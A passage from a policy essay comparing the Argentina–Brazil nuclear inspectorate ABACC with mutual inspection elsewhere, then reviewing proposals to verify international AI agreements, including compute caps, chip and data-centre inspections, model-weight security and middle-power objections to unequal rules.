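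Milei's closeness to Washington could also affect whether Argentina accepts the Additional Protocol. If Argentina accepted it, Brazil would be the only country still relying on ABACC instead. Brazil lost Argentina as an ally against the NPT in a similar way in 1995.

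## 1992 to 2026: attempts to repeat the model in other regions

ABACC is still the only nuclear inspectorate that two countries run between themselves, though people began suggesting copies almost as soon as it was created. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, thought regional inspection could help in South Asia, the Middle East and perhaps Korea. Most participants at the 1998 workshop in Doyle's report doubted that the lessons would apply elsewhere. They thought Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger reasons to want a bomb than Argentina or Brazil ever had.

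### The two Koreas

North and South Korea agreed to inspect each other in the same month that Argentina and Brazil signed their agreement with the IAEA. The two Koreas settled the text on 31 December 1991, and it took effect on 19 February 1992. It was stricter than ABACC's treaty in that it banned enrichment and reprocessing plants. Under Article 4, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea* (1992), each side could choose what to inspect in the other, but the choice had to be "agreed upon between the two sides". A Joint Nuclear Control Commission would work out the procedures.

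The words "agreed upon" gave each side a veto over every site. In their treaty, Argentina and Brazil had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, so they only had to negotiate the procedures at each plant.

The Korean commission met 13 times between March 1992 and January 1993, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea*, and never agreed on an inspection. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*, a mid-1990s paper by Cheon, sets out the two positions. South Korea wanted each side to visit up to 56 places a year, 20 of them military bases. Some inspections would come at 24 hours' notice, with no right to refuse. North Korea objected that this broke Article 4 of the declaration, and the article's wording supported that objection.

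The main obstacle to the inspections was a dispute over what each side should open. North Korea offered its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and demanded to see every American base in the South, to check that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons. South Korea insisted on equal numbers, with nuclear plants exchanged for nuclear plants and bases for bases. Both positions made some sense. South Korea's nuclear plants had been under comprehensive IAEA safeguards since 1975, so the North would have learned little about what worried it by touring them. Under the North's proposal, though, the South would have had to open all of its main ally's bases and see only one site in return. Argentina and Brazil had an easier exchange to make, because each had a secret enrichment plant that the other wanted to see.

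North Korea was meanwhile admitting the IAEA, whose inspectors began work there in May 1992. The Independent reported a fruitless meeting between the Koreas just as an international team arrived in the North. In June, North Korea argued that the IAEA's visits had removed all suspicion. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, had admitted each other's inspectors before the IAEA's at the plants that the IAEA had no right to enter. A government that fears its neighbour may well find it easier to admit international inspectors than its neighbour's.

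South Korea cancelled its 1992 military exercise with the United States, Team Spirit, and then offered to cancel the next one if inspections began. North Korea refused to discuss inspections until the South cancelled the exercise. The commission never met after January 1993, and that March the North announced it was leaving the NPT.

Cheon blames a complete lack of trust, North Korea's resistance to openness, and both sides' limited ability to monitor each other from a distance. Verification therefore depended on visits, the most intrusive kind of check. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent years on hotlines, notifications and data exchanges before they allowed such visits.

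Cheon's 2001 workshop paper, *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula*, proposed starting again with modest confidence-building steps, followed by mutual inspections, a Korean version of ABACC called KANAC, and finally an agreement with the IAEA. KANAC would have had the right to start special inspections itself, to make it more independent of the two governments. Another participant thought the preparations would build confidence on their own, since each side would have to list its plants and material and receive preliminary visits. A third doubted that a lack of procedures was what held the two Koreas back, and added that Argentina and Brazil had never feared that their states would cease to exist.

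Later events have supported that objection more than the proposal. In October 2002, according to NTI, North Korea admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which the declaration had banned, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. War on the Rocks still recommends ABACC's history as a guide for the Koreas, but concedes that the problem now is persuading the North to disarm. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) considers rapid, total disarmament unrealistic and suggests starting with caps on parts of the programme. Inspectors would then have to work in a country that still had nuclear weapons, which ABACC has never had to do.

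### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan made a much smaller promise and have kept it for much longer. On 31 December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of the installations' latitudes and longitudes every 1 January. They have done so every year since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after firing missiles at each other.

The lists make it less likely that one country will hit a reactor by mistake in a war and spread radiation over both. They also keep a channel of communication open when almost all others have closed. But they do not show how much material a plant holds or what it is for, and nobody checks them. A government that leaves out a secret plant gives up the agreement's protection for it, which is some incentive to be honest, but a weak one if the government trusts secrecy more than its neighbour's word. After the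 first exchange, each side reportedly suspected the other of omitting an enrichment plant.

A shared grievance was not enough to produce mutual inspection between India and Pakistan. Both rejected the NPT and had trouble with foreign suppliers, and Pakistan proposed mutual inspections in 1979. India refused, partly because it was also worried about China, which a deal with Pakistan would not have covered, whereas Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear-armed neighbour to consider.

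India and Pakistan both now have nuclear weapons, so neither has promised to keep all its nuclear material in peaceful use, which is the promise ABACC checks. They could still inspect each other's civilian plants, but they would learn little about the weapons they fear, and the IAEA already inspects some of those plants.

### The Middle East

Israel showed the most interest in ABACC when American researchers ran workshops about it in the Middle East, according to a participant at the 2001 Korean meeting. Officials from its defence ministry and atomic energy commission studied the wording of the agreements. They considered the IAEA's approach unacceptable because Israel would not believe a finding that Iran had no weapons programme unless Israelis had taken part in the inspections.

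This is a good argument for peer inspection between enemies, because the country most afraid of being cheated can do the inspecting itself. But Israel would have to open its own nuclear plants in return. It has never joined the NPT, and most analysts believe it has had nuclear weapons for decades. The participant also said that the Israelis wanted the Arab states to become democracies first, which might take 50 years.

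ABACC staff have promoted the model too. Marzo presented it in *Regional Arrangements* (2004) at a workshop in Dubai on ridding the Gulf of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2011, ABACC and Euratom described their work to about 275 people from 97 countries at an IAEA forum in Vienna on a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East. Iran did not attend, and Arab participants verbally attacked Israel, according to ECFR, a European think tank.

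The most detailed recent proposal, *Nuclear Verification in a Middle East WMD Free Zone* (Carlson 2021), is by a former head of Australia's safeguards office. The zone would cover the 22 Arab League members, Iran and Israel. The IAEA would have the central role, and a regional body would add mutual inspections to build trust. Carlson suggests that each government should ask what checks it would want on the states it fears, and then accept the same checks itself.

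That is a sensible way to design inspections, but it doesn't settle what to do about weapons that only one member has. Carlson accepts that Israel might take on its commitments in stages. Carlson also wants limits on enrichment and reprocessing, arguing that even under inspection, a country with enrichment plants could move towards a bomb before its neighbours had time to react. Argentina and Brazil both kept their enrichment plants, so Middle Eastern countries would need to accept stricter rules despite trusting each other much less.

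Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's former foreign minister, proposed another body in 2025, weeks after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The article *In this time of rancour, fear and war, peaceful nuclear cooperation* sets out the plan for the Middle East Network for Atomic Research and Advancement (Menara). Menara would promote co-operation on nuclear energy among states that reject nuclear weapons and commit to mutual verification, according to *Former Iranian foreign minister proposes regional nuclear pact*. As described, it would exclude Israel until Israel disarmed.

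Menara might suit Iran and Saudi Arabia better, since neither has nuclear weapons. But Iran has years of enrichment experience and Saudi Arabia has almost none. Brazil would not accept inspection while its nuclear program was behind Argentina's, and Saudi Arabia could object for the same reason.

Middle Eastern governments also disagree about whether nuclear safeguards can come before peace. At the 2011 forum, several states said that safeguards on all nuclear activities need not wait for a peace settlement, while others answered that safeguards could not be addressed separately from a stable peace, according to the chair's summary (IAEA, 2011). *The Arms Control–Regional Security Nexus in the Middle East* (Erästö, 2020) finds that this disagreement has held up every attempt so far.

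Israel's arsenal is probably the harder problem. Africa's experience suggests that a zone has to wait until the weapons are gone. African states called for a nuclear-free continent in 1964, but South Africa's weapons programme stood in the way. They began drafting a treaty only after South Africa had abandoned that programme, and signed it in 1996. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Towards a more secure and WMD free Middle East*, sees no sign that Israel has become easier to persuade since a zone was first proposed.

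Mutual inspection would also mean Israelis inspecting plants in Iran and Iranians inspecting plants in Israel, as a speaker noted at a meeting of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018). Inspectors learn where the important equipment is and how well the building protects it, which could help an air force plan an attack. After the bombing in June 2025, European governments had to press Iran to readmit even the IAEA's inspectors, and persuading it to admit Israelis would be much harder.

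### Euratom, the other working system

Euratom began inspecting in 1960, ten years before the NPT took effect. Doyle describes ABACC as modelled on Euratom, but the two differ in who employs the inspectors and what happens to an offender.

Euratom's inspectors are permanent officials of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. The Euratom Treaty gives them access at all times to places, records and people. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial help, put the company under outside management for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it imposed outside management on a German fuel factory at Lingen, and the company lost its appeal to the European Court of Justice.

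| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 EU states, including nuclear-armed France | Argentina and Brazil |
| Inspectors | Permanent European Commission officials | People on loan from each country's nuclear sector, who inspect the other country |
| Penalties | The Commission can punish companies directly | None of its own; the injured country can suspend or end the treaty |
| Disputes | The Court of Justice decides | The two governments negotiate |
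| Military uses | Euratom does not inspect material for defence | The treaty bans weapons and has special rules for submarine fuel |

According to Marzo, ABACC's budget in 2004 was only $3 million, not counting equipment or the inspectors' salaries. Euratom is more expensive, and its members give up more independence because they accept inspectors and judges they cannot overrule. A government that resents outside inspection would probably find ABACC's terms easier to accept. Governments outside the arrangement have more reason to believe Euratom, since no two of its members could agree between themselves to ignore a violation.

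Euratom also treats its members more equally than the NPT does. The NPT does not require France to accept inspection, but Euratom's inspectors check civilian material there as they do in Germany. They do not inspect France's military plants.

Euratom and ABACC both had to show the IAEA that their inspections were reliable. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom would let Western Europe inspect itself. Under the compromise, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verified their findings. The Quadripartite Agreement later followed the same approach. In practice, IAEA staff sometimes only observed Euratom's work. A participant at the 2001 workshop who had dealt with Euratom in the 1980s recalled that this had not suited the IAEA. ABACC and IAEA inspectors generally work side by side at a plant and write separate reports.

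Western Europe was an unusually easy place to set up such a system. The member states were creating a common market at the same time, and most of them relied on the same American military protection. France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years, but by 1957 neither expected another.

### What separates the cases

Aguilar (2013), in *Brasil – Argentina e o Sistema Regional de Salvaguardas Nucleares*, attributes ABACC to the two governments' political will. That is true, but it doesn't help predict which other rivals will agree, because the main evidence of political will is the agreement itself. The conditions below are easier to check in advance, although the entries are rough judgements.

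| Case | Comparable programmes | No arsenal | Little fear of attack | Shared outside critic | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Euratom | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The two Koreas, 1992 | No | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| India and Pakistan | Roughly | No | No | Yes | No, only lists |
| Israel and Iran | No | No | No | No | No |

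A country with nuclear weapons can still accept inspection of its civilian plants, as France does, but it cannot promise that all its nuclear material is for peaceful use. India and Pakistan shared an outside critic, but that was not enough for them to repeat the model. Of the factors in the table, only fear of attack matches the result in every case.

That match is weak evidence. Suppose that each condition had nothing to do with the result and that a coin toss had filled in its column. Any one column would match all five results with a probability of 1 in 32, and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is

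1 − (31/32)⁴ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 per cent. The real problem is worse, because the results were already known when scholars began looking for conditions. Fear may also be partly an effect of inspection rather than a cause. Argentina and Brazil had visited each other's plants for years before they signed the inspection treaty of 1991, and the visits probably made each less afraid of the other.

A lack of fear between two countries is also not enough to produce a joint inspectorate. Japan and South Korea both have large civilian nuclear programmes and no nuclear weapons, and neither expects the other to attack. They have never created a body like ABACC and have little reason to, because both already accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil were on good enough terms to inspect each other, but they also had plants that no other inspectors could enter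 and suppliers who wanted reassurance about those plants.

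## 2023 to 2026: plans to verify AI agreements and objections to unequal AI rules

No treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre, and no international agency exists to send them. In that respect, the leading AI companies' data centres are about as closed to other governments as Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu was in the early 1980s. Since 2023, researchers have published many plans to open them to inspection, several of which borrow from the IAEA or the NPT.

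### An agency for AI and a treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the fuller plans. Like the IAEA, an International AI Agency would spread the benefits of the technology and check that countries follow safety rules. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart to the NPT, and would let countries import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their rules for AI developers. Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies are involved. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

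Every country would need the certificate, but losing imports would hurt a country that buys all its chips much more than one that controls part of the supply chain. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's fifth and last phase. Argentina and Brazil faced a similar situation in the 1970s, when the nuclear exporting countries agreed on conditions among themselves and then presented them to their customers.

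Other plans would limit training directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has worked out a stricter version. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

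The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs this agreement. The council could admit others later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that the rules are easy to change. They say its membership reflects geopolitical reality. Countries that stayed out of the agreement could face sanctions.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives other countries more say. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries that the others elect. Each member has one vote and no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. But the draft is harsher than the NPT on countries that refuse to join. India ran reactors while staying outside the NPT, whereas non-members of this treaty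 could not own or operate unsupervised AI chips that might lead to superintelligence.

The training limit is the same for every country but would affect them differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit but would stay in use, because the agreement restricts only new training. A country whose developers had not yet exceeded the limit could not train an equivalent model. The NPT similarly divides countries by whether they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

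The AI plan has two advantages over the nuclear rules. The leaders would have to stop advancing too, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states went on building weapons. Anyone can also download both of those models, so a latecomer would still have access to some of what is above the line.

### Who would have to protect the weights

Belfield's proposal comes closest to an obligation to secure model weights. Developers would tell their government what they do "to protect model weights from theft", and the rules would become stricter as models became more capable. Security would be measured on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and according to Belfield, no company had reached even that level in 2024. The fourth and fifth levels, for defence against foreign states, might require help from domestic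 intelligence agencies. At first, national regulators would check developers' compliance. The international agency would monitor whether countries kept to the rules and would later try out inspections of data centres.

The book's draft treaty requires inspectors to protect the material they inspect. Under Article IV, a country that plans a medium-sized training run must hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, with "protections against duplication or unauthorized disclosure". The agency may also ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and promises "robust security practices" in return. Security would matter a great deal because an agency holding models from many countries would be an obvious target for theft.

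*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats weight security mainly as a tool for checking other rules. Inspectors who watch a data centre can see everything a model is used for if its weights cannot leave, but not if copies exist elsewhere. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from past security treaties, says only that nations may justifiably want to secure the weights of highly dangerous systems.

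| Proposal | Who protects the weights | Who checks | Who gets special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Developers of the largest models | National regulators, under an international agency | Smaller developers are exempt; countries without certified rules lose chip imports |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The agency, for what it inspects | The agency | The Security Council's permanent members have guaranteed seats |
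| Scher and Thiergart | Whoever runs the data centre | The United States and China check each other | The scheme is designed around two powers |
| *Governing dual-use technologies* | Nations that want to | On-site inspectors, as one option | AI leaders might get permanent seats or extra votes |

ABACC is an awkward precedent for any of these duties. Its inspectors check whether a government has diverted its own uranium, not whether guards and fences keep thieves out. Governments have been much more reluctant to let outsiders judge the second task, known as physical protection. Irma Argüello, who chairs NPSGlobal, a security foundation in Buenos Aires, complains that they treat nuclear security as a sovereign matter. *Safety is not Enough* (Argüello, 2025) counts 138 parties to the amended convention on protecting nuclear material, so it goes too far in saying that no binding convention on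 nuclear security exists. But that convention has no inspectorate. An obligation to secure AI model weights, checked by foreign inspectors, would therefore go further than nuclear law does.

### Three studies of how states could check each other

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) sorts possible agreements by whether countries could verify them. The paper calls a country that shows it has kept the rules a Prover and a country that examines the evidence a Verifier. Under some agreements each country is both, as Argentina and Brazil are when they inspect each other.

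The paper finds that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal. They would need about five years of serious work before they could verify rules about what computers in a data centre are doing, and rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to check even then. The paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and training spread over many small sites.

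One of the main ideas in plans to verify AI agreements is a data centre that both sides have examined and trust. A country could run tests there on a confidential model, and the other side would see the result without seeing the model. As with ABACC, neither country would have to rely on a machine that only the other controlled.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that a country's declared uses of AI chips are what it says they are, and confirming that it has no large undeclared uses. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence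 work.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get round the technical layers until much more research is done. They also warn that some checking devices could be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such use. This risk is serious for a country that imports its chips, because a supplier that could switch off its data centres would have more power over it than the Nuclear Suppliers Group ever had over Brazil.

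Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about starting early, because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Most of this resembles the work ABACC's inspectors already do. But countries would have to either admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings now or wait years for a less intrusive method.

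All three studies leave the choice of rules to governments. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. From another country's point of view, weight security would then be a way of keeping competitors behind.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. A public database of published information about AI scores well because it needs nobody's permission. A complete list of the hardware in each data centre, like the inventory of nuclear material that a plant operator submits, scores poorly because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. This low score is too pessimistic if only two countries are involved, because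 Argentina and Brazil had set up a body to collect both countries' inventories before they gave the IAEA the same right.

### Objections to a new hierarchy

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes a Brazilian case against restricting model weights. Vinicius Santana Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District but does not present the paper as an official position. The argument starts from the uneven spread of computing power. China and the United States together have 49 of the world's cloud regions with AI chips, and all other countries combined have 52. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters.

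Most countries can't train an advanced model, so their best option is to download one whose developer has published the weights and adapt it on their own machines. If that becomes impossible, Gomes expects these countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies or to turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised services. Governments would then know less about how people were using AI.

This conflicts directly with a weight security obligation, because a developer cannot publish a model's weights and also protect them from copying. A rule that covered only the few most dangerous models would harm countries like Brazil less, though those may be the models they most want. Gomes's evidence that restrictions push people into hidden channels is weaker. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, which proves that some buyers evade controls but not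 that the controls increase the total risk.

Gomes supports international oversight through safeguards inside the chips and a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's. But the chips would still come from a few suppliers, so the dependence that Gomes objects to would move from the models to the hardware.

Argüello is much more worried about published weights, and calls them the "fissile core" of AI. But the paper also warns that copying nuclear safeguards "risks importing its structural asymmetries", which favoured some powers and constrained others. Brazilian and Argentine diplomats made a similar objection to the NPT. Argüello's later *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) argues that most countries will buy military AI from abroad and may be "importing dependency" along with it. It calls for training and expertise on equal terms for all countries,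 and for voluntary peer reviews that begin with matters nobody needs to keep secret.

Governments endorsed a mild version of this complaint in UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, on military AI, which recognises a need to narrow the gap in AI between developed and developing countries. This is a much weaker objection than India and Brazil's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

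The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a bargain. Binding rules would cover only extreme risks from the most powerful systems, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and governments would keep full discretion over most other matters. In exchange, poorer countries would get help adapting open models and a share in regional computing centres. The foundation doubts that binding rules would attract broad support "unless access is part of the same bargain". Article IV of the NPT contains a similar promise, and many of the treaty's members feel that the nuclear suppliers never fully honoured it, so a vague promise of access would probably persuade few of them a second time.

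Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees more opportunity than injustice for middle powers. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's promises, countries such as India, Singapore and South Korea could certify AI systems and mediate between the two. This would give middle powers a say that the NPT never gave them. But a certifier needs access to the systems, and it is not obvious why either power would give India access that it denies its rival. Tran also finds that these countries gain from delaying and keeping their options open, which gives them a reason not to commit to any treaty.

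### Duties that follow capability

Defenders of unequal rules can reply that AI capability is itself unequal. A country with no advanced models has no dangerous weights to protect, so a threshold that does not apply to it is not unfair to it. Belfield argues on practical grounds that the rules would burden only a handful of companies, which can easily afford them.

Under the NPT, the countries with the most dangerous technology accept the least inspection. A capability threshold would instead give such countries the heaviest duties, which makes it a good answer to the objection about unequal duties. The problem comes when the most capable countries also get more control over the rules. A council of the United States and China, or extra votes for AI leaders, would let the countries with the most at stake decide where the threshold goes.

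Small changes in the computing threshold can change whom it binds. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and expects it to rise so that it always applies only to the largest models. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at 10²⁴. Their limit might have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, and a lower limit would bind more of the countries trying to catch up.

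Past treaties only partly support the reply. In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days at Uppsala University in Sweden working with a database of arms control agreements. One team's paper, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly the parties could check each other. The score combined factors such as the number of checks, how intrusive they were, and whether a country could delay or refuse them.

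Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored higher, but only by about 14 points on average. The American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties scored highest: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.7). The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers a weapon that could kill millions, scored 18.8. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to political symmetry, since the two superpowers were equally able to demand inspections and wanted them equally.

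That is some encouragement for inspection between equals, in AI as in nuclear energy, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which six powers obtained inspections of one much weaker country, came fourth with 48.8. Pressure can apparently produce thorough inspections too, at least for a while. The United States left the deal in 2018. The scores also depend on weightings the team chose. For AI, the team expects duties to rise with capability mainly through reporting requirements, and thinks governments will be much slower to accept deep access to models.

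### The United States withdraws two models

In 2026, the US government restricted the release of AI models without any treaty. A presidential order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

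Other countries whose companies relied on those models had no vote on the decision and no inspectors who could judge the reasons for it. A government worried about misuse may have good reasons to act fast, and 19 days is not long. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The episode makes the fear of dependence in Gomes's and Argüello's papers harder to dismiss as theoretical. It also weakens the American position in any negotiation over common rules, because other governments can ask whether the United States would accept another country having the same power.

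### Who did the inspecting in 33 treaties

Another team at the Uppsala event, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looked at who carries out inspections. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, counted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties.

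Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data, though they count 31 agreements, and give enough detail to recover the numbers behind the percentages:

| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The other parties | 58 | 20 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

These figures count mechanisms, so a treaty with ten kinds of inspection weighs ten times as much as a treaty with one. Comparing the percentages also makes the precedent for institutions look more one-sided than it is, because even in multilateral treaties the parties did slightly more than half of the inspecting themselves.

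ABACC does not fit neatly into either row. Marzo (2025) describes a joint agency that works through mutual inspections, so a researcher could reasonably classify it as inspection by the other party or by an institution. Neither team names the three bilateral exceptions or explains how it classified ABACC. If ABACC counts as an institution, it may account for some of the three. If it counts as inspection by the other party, the 95 per cent includes a case in which a permanent agency plans the visits and evaluates the results. The percentages would hardly change, but anyone who used them to choose between mutual inspection and an institution would miss that Argentina and Brazil have had both since 1992. Another study from the event, by Schwab, excludes ABACC because it covers only agreements that the United States, Russia or China signed.

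Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that bilateral exchanges would not be enough for AI. They want a new agency organised like the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

Part of their case is about numbers. If every member of a treaty inspects every other, n members need

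n × (n − 1)

sets of inspections. Two countries need 2, ten need 90, and the NPT's 191 parties would need 36,290. That rules out mutual inspection for a universal treaty, but it is less of a problem for AI while so few countries train the most advanced models. Five countries would need only 20.

A stronger reason is that an agreement between two countries can't bind a third. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Argentina and Brazil never had this problem because no third country in the region was close to a bomb. India did, and cited China when it turned down inspections with Pakistan.

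The Uppsala team also argue that a neutral agency's findings are harder to dismiss as political. ABACC's history supports this, because foreign suppliers wanted assurance from the IAEA as well. The team propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, because governments seldom accuse a country with a powerful protector. Argentina's silence about the shafts at Cachimbo suggests that governments may be just as slow to accuse a friendly country.

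The team acknowledge that the comparison with arms control has limits. Inspectors at the international agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Borrowing experts for short missions, as ABACC does, would solve some of this pay problem. But ABACC borrows from nuclear sectors that the two governments largely run, whereas most AI experts work for competitors of the companies they would inspect.

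Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with "bilateral" oversight, by which they mean a government checking its own country's AI companies. These checks might produce useful expertise, but they would not reassure another country, just as Brazil's nuclear commission could not reassure Argentina by inspecting Brazilian plants.

### No proposal for an AI version of ABACC

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy ABACC for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the Quadripartite Agreement among its sources, which is about as close as the literature comes. The 2025 paper by Argüello, an Argentine non-proliferation specialist, does not mention ABACC. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* instead suggests that ABACC would be a good place to test AI tools for nuclear inspectors, because Argentina and Brazil already trust each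 other.

The neglect of ABACC is understandable, because most of these writers have the United States and China in mind, and the American–Soviet treaties are the obvious model for two superpowers. ABACC is more relevant to countries that share a complaint about the rules, and no two such countries yet have advanced AI programmes that alarm each other.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders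 had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

By early December, neither government had announced a right to inspect the other's data centres or a common standard for protecting model weights. The dialogue resembles the working group that Argentina and Brazil set up in November 1985, which also provided for regular meetings but not inspections. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other five years later.

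## What rival states would have to check to verify that model weights are secure

ABACC checks whether the host government is diverting nuclear material, whereas an obligation to secure model weights is mainly meant to prevent theft by outsiders. Argentines inspect Brazilian nuclear plants in case Brazil is cheating Argentina, but if they inspected how well a Brazilian data centre protected an AI model, Brazil would be the possible victim and the inspectors would come from a country that might want a copy.

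The host government could also cheat by overstating its precautions or secretly passing a model to an ally. But developers usually have their own reasons to protect a valuable model, so inspectors would probably find carelessness more often than fraud.

Nobody appears to have published a part-by-part comparison with ABACC, and the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Part of ABACC's system | Equivalent for model weights | How well it carries over |
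|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A list of sites, authorised copies and people with access | Well, though the list would also help a thief |
| Accounting | A register of copies and storage drives | Badly, because it cannot reveal an extra copy |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on servers, cameras, and limiters on outgoing cables | Fairly well |
| Cross-inspection | Each country's engineers check the other's data centres | Badly between countries that might steal from each other |
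| Anomaly procedure | An automatic cut-off, followed by a joint inquiry | Only if it works much faster |
| Outside confirmation | A neutral body repeats some of the checks | No such body exists |

### Why a stocktake cannot find a stolen copy

Declaration would work much as it does at a nuclear plant. The operator would describe where the weights are, who can open the files and every route by which data can leave, and inspectors would compare the description with the building. *Activating ASL-3 protections*, which Anthropic published when it launched Claude Opus 4, illustrates the kind of controls they would find. The company had more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, staff computers could run only approved programs, and the company limited how fast data could leave the machines holding the model. These controls were mainly meant to stop criminals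 and other non-state attackers, so an agreement meant to protect weights from foreign intelligence services would have to require more.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) summarises the five security levels that RAND proposed. A system at the fourth level can probably stop most standard operations by the best state hackers, and one at the fifth could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. Both definitions are predictions about an attacker, which makes them hard to verify. An inspector can weigh 8 kg of plutonium, but can't observe whether a data centre would withstand a spy agency that has not yet tried to break in.

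Material accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights. It works for uranium because stolen uranium is missing from the plant, whereas an intruder can steal weights by copying them and leave the originals in place. If a developer had 40 authorised copies of a model and an intruder made another, inspectors would still count 40 at the next stocktake, however precise their measurements.

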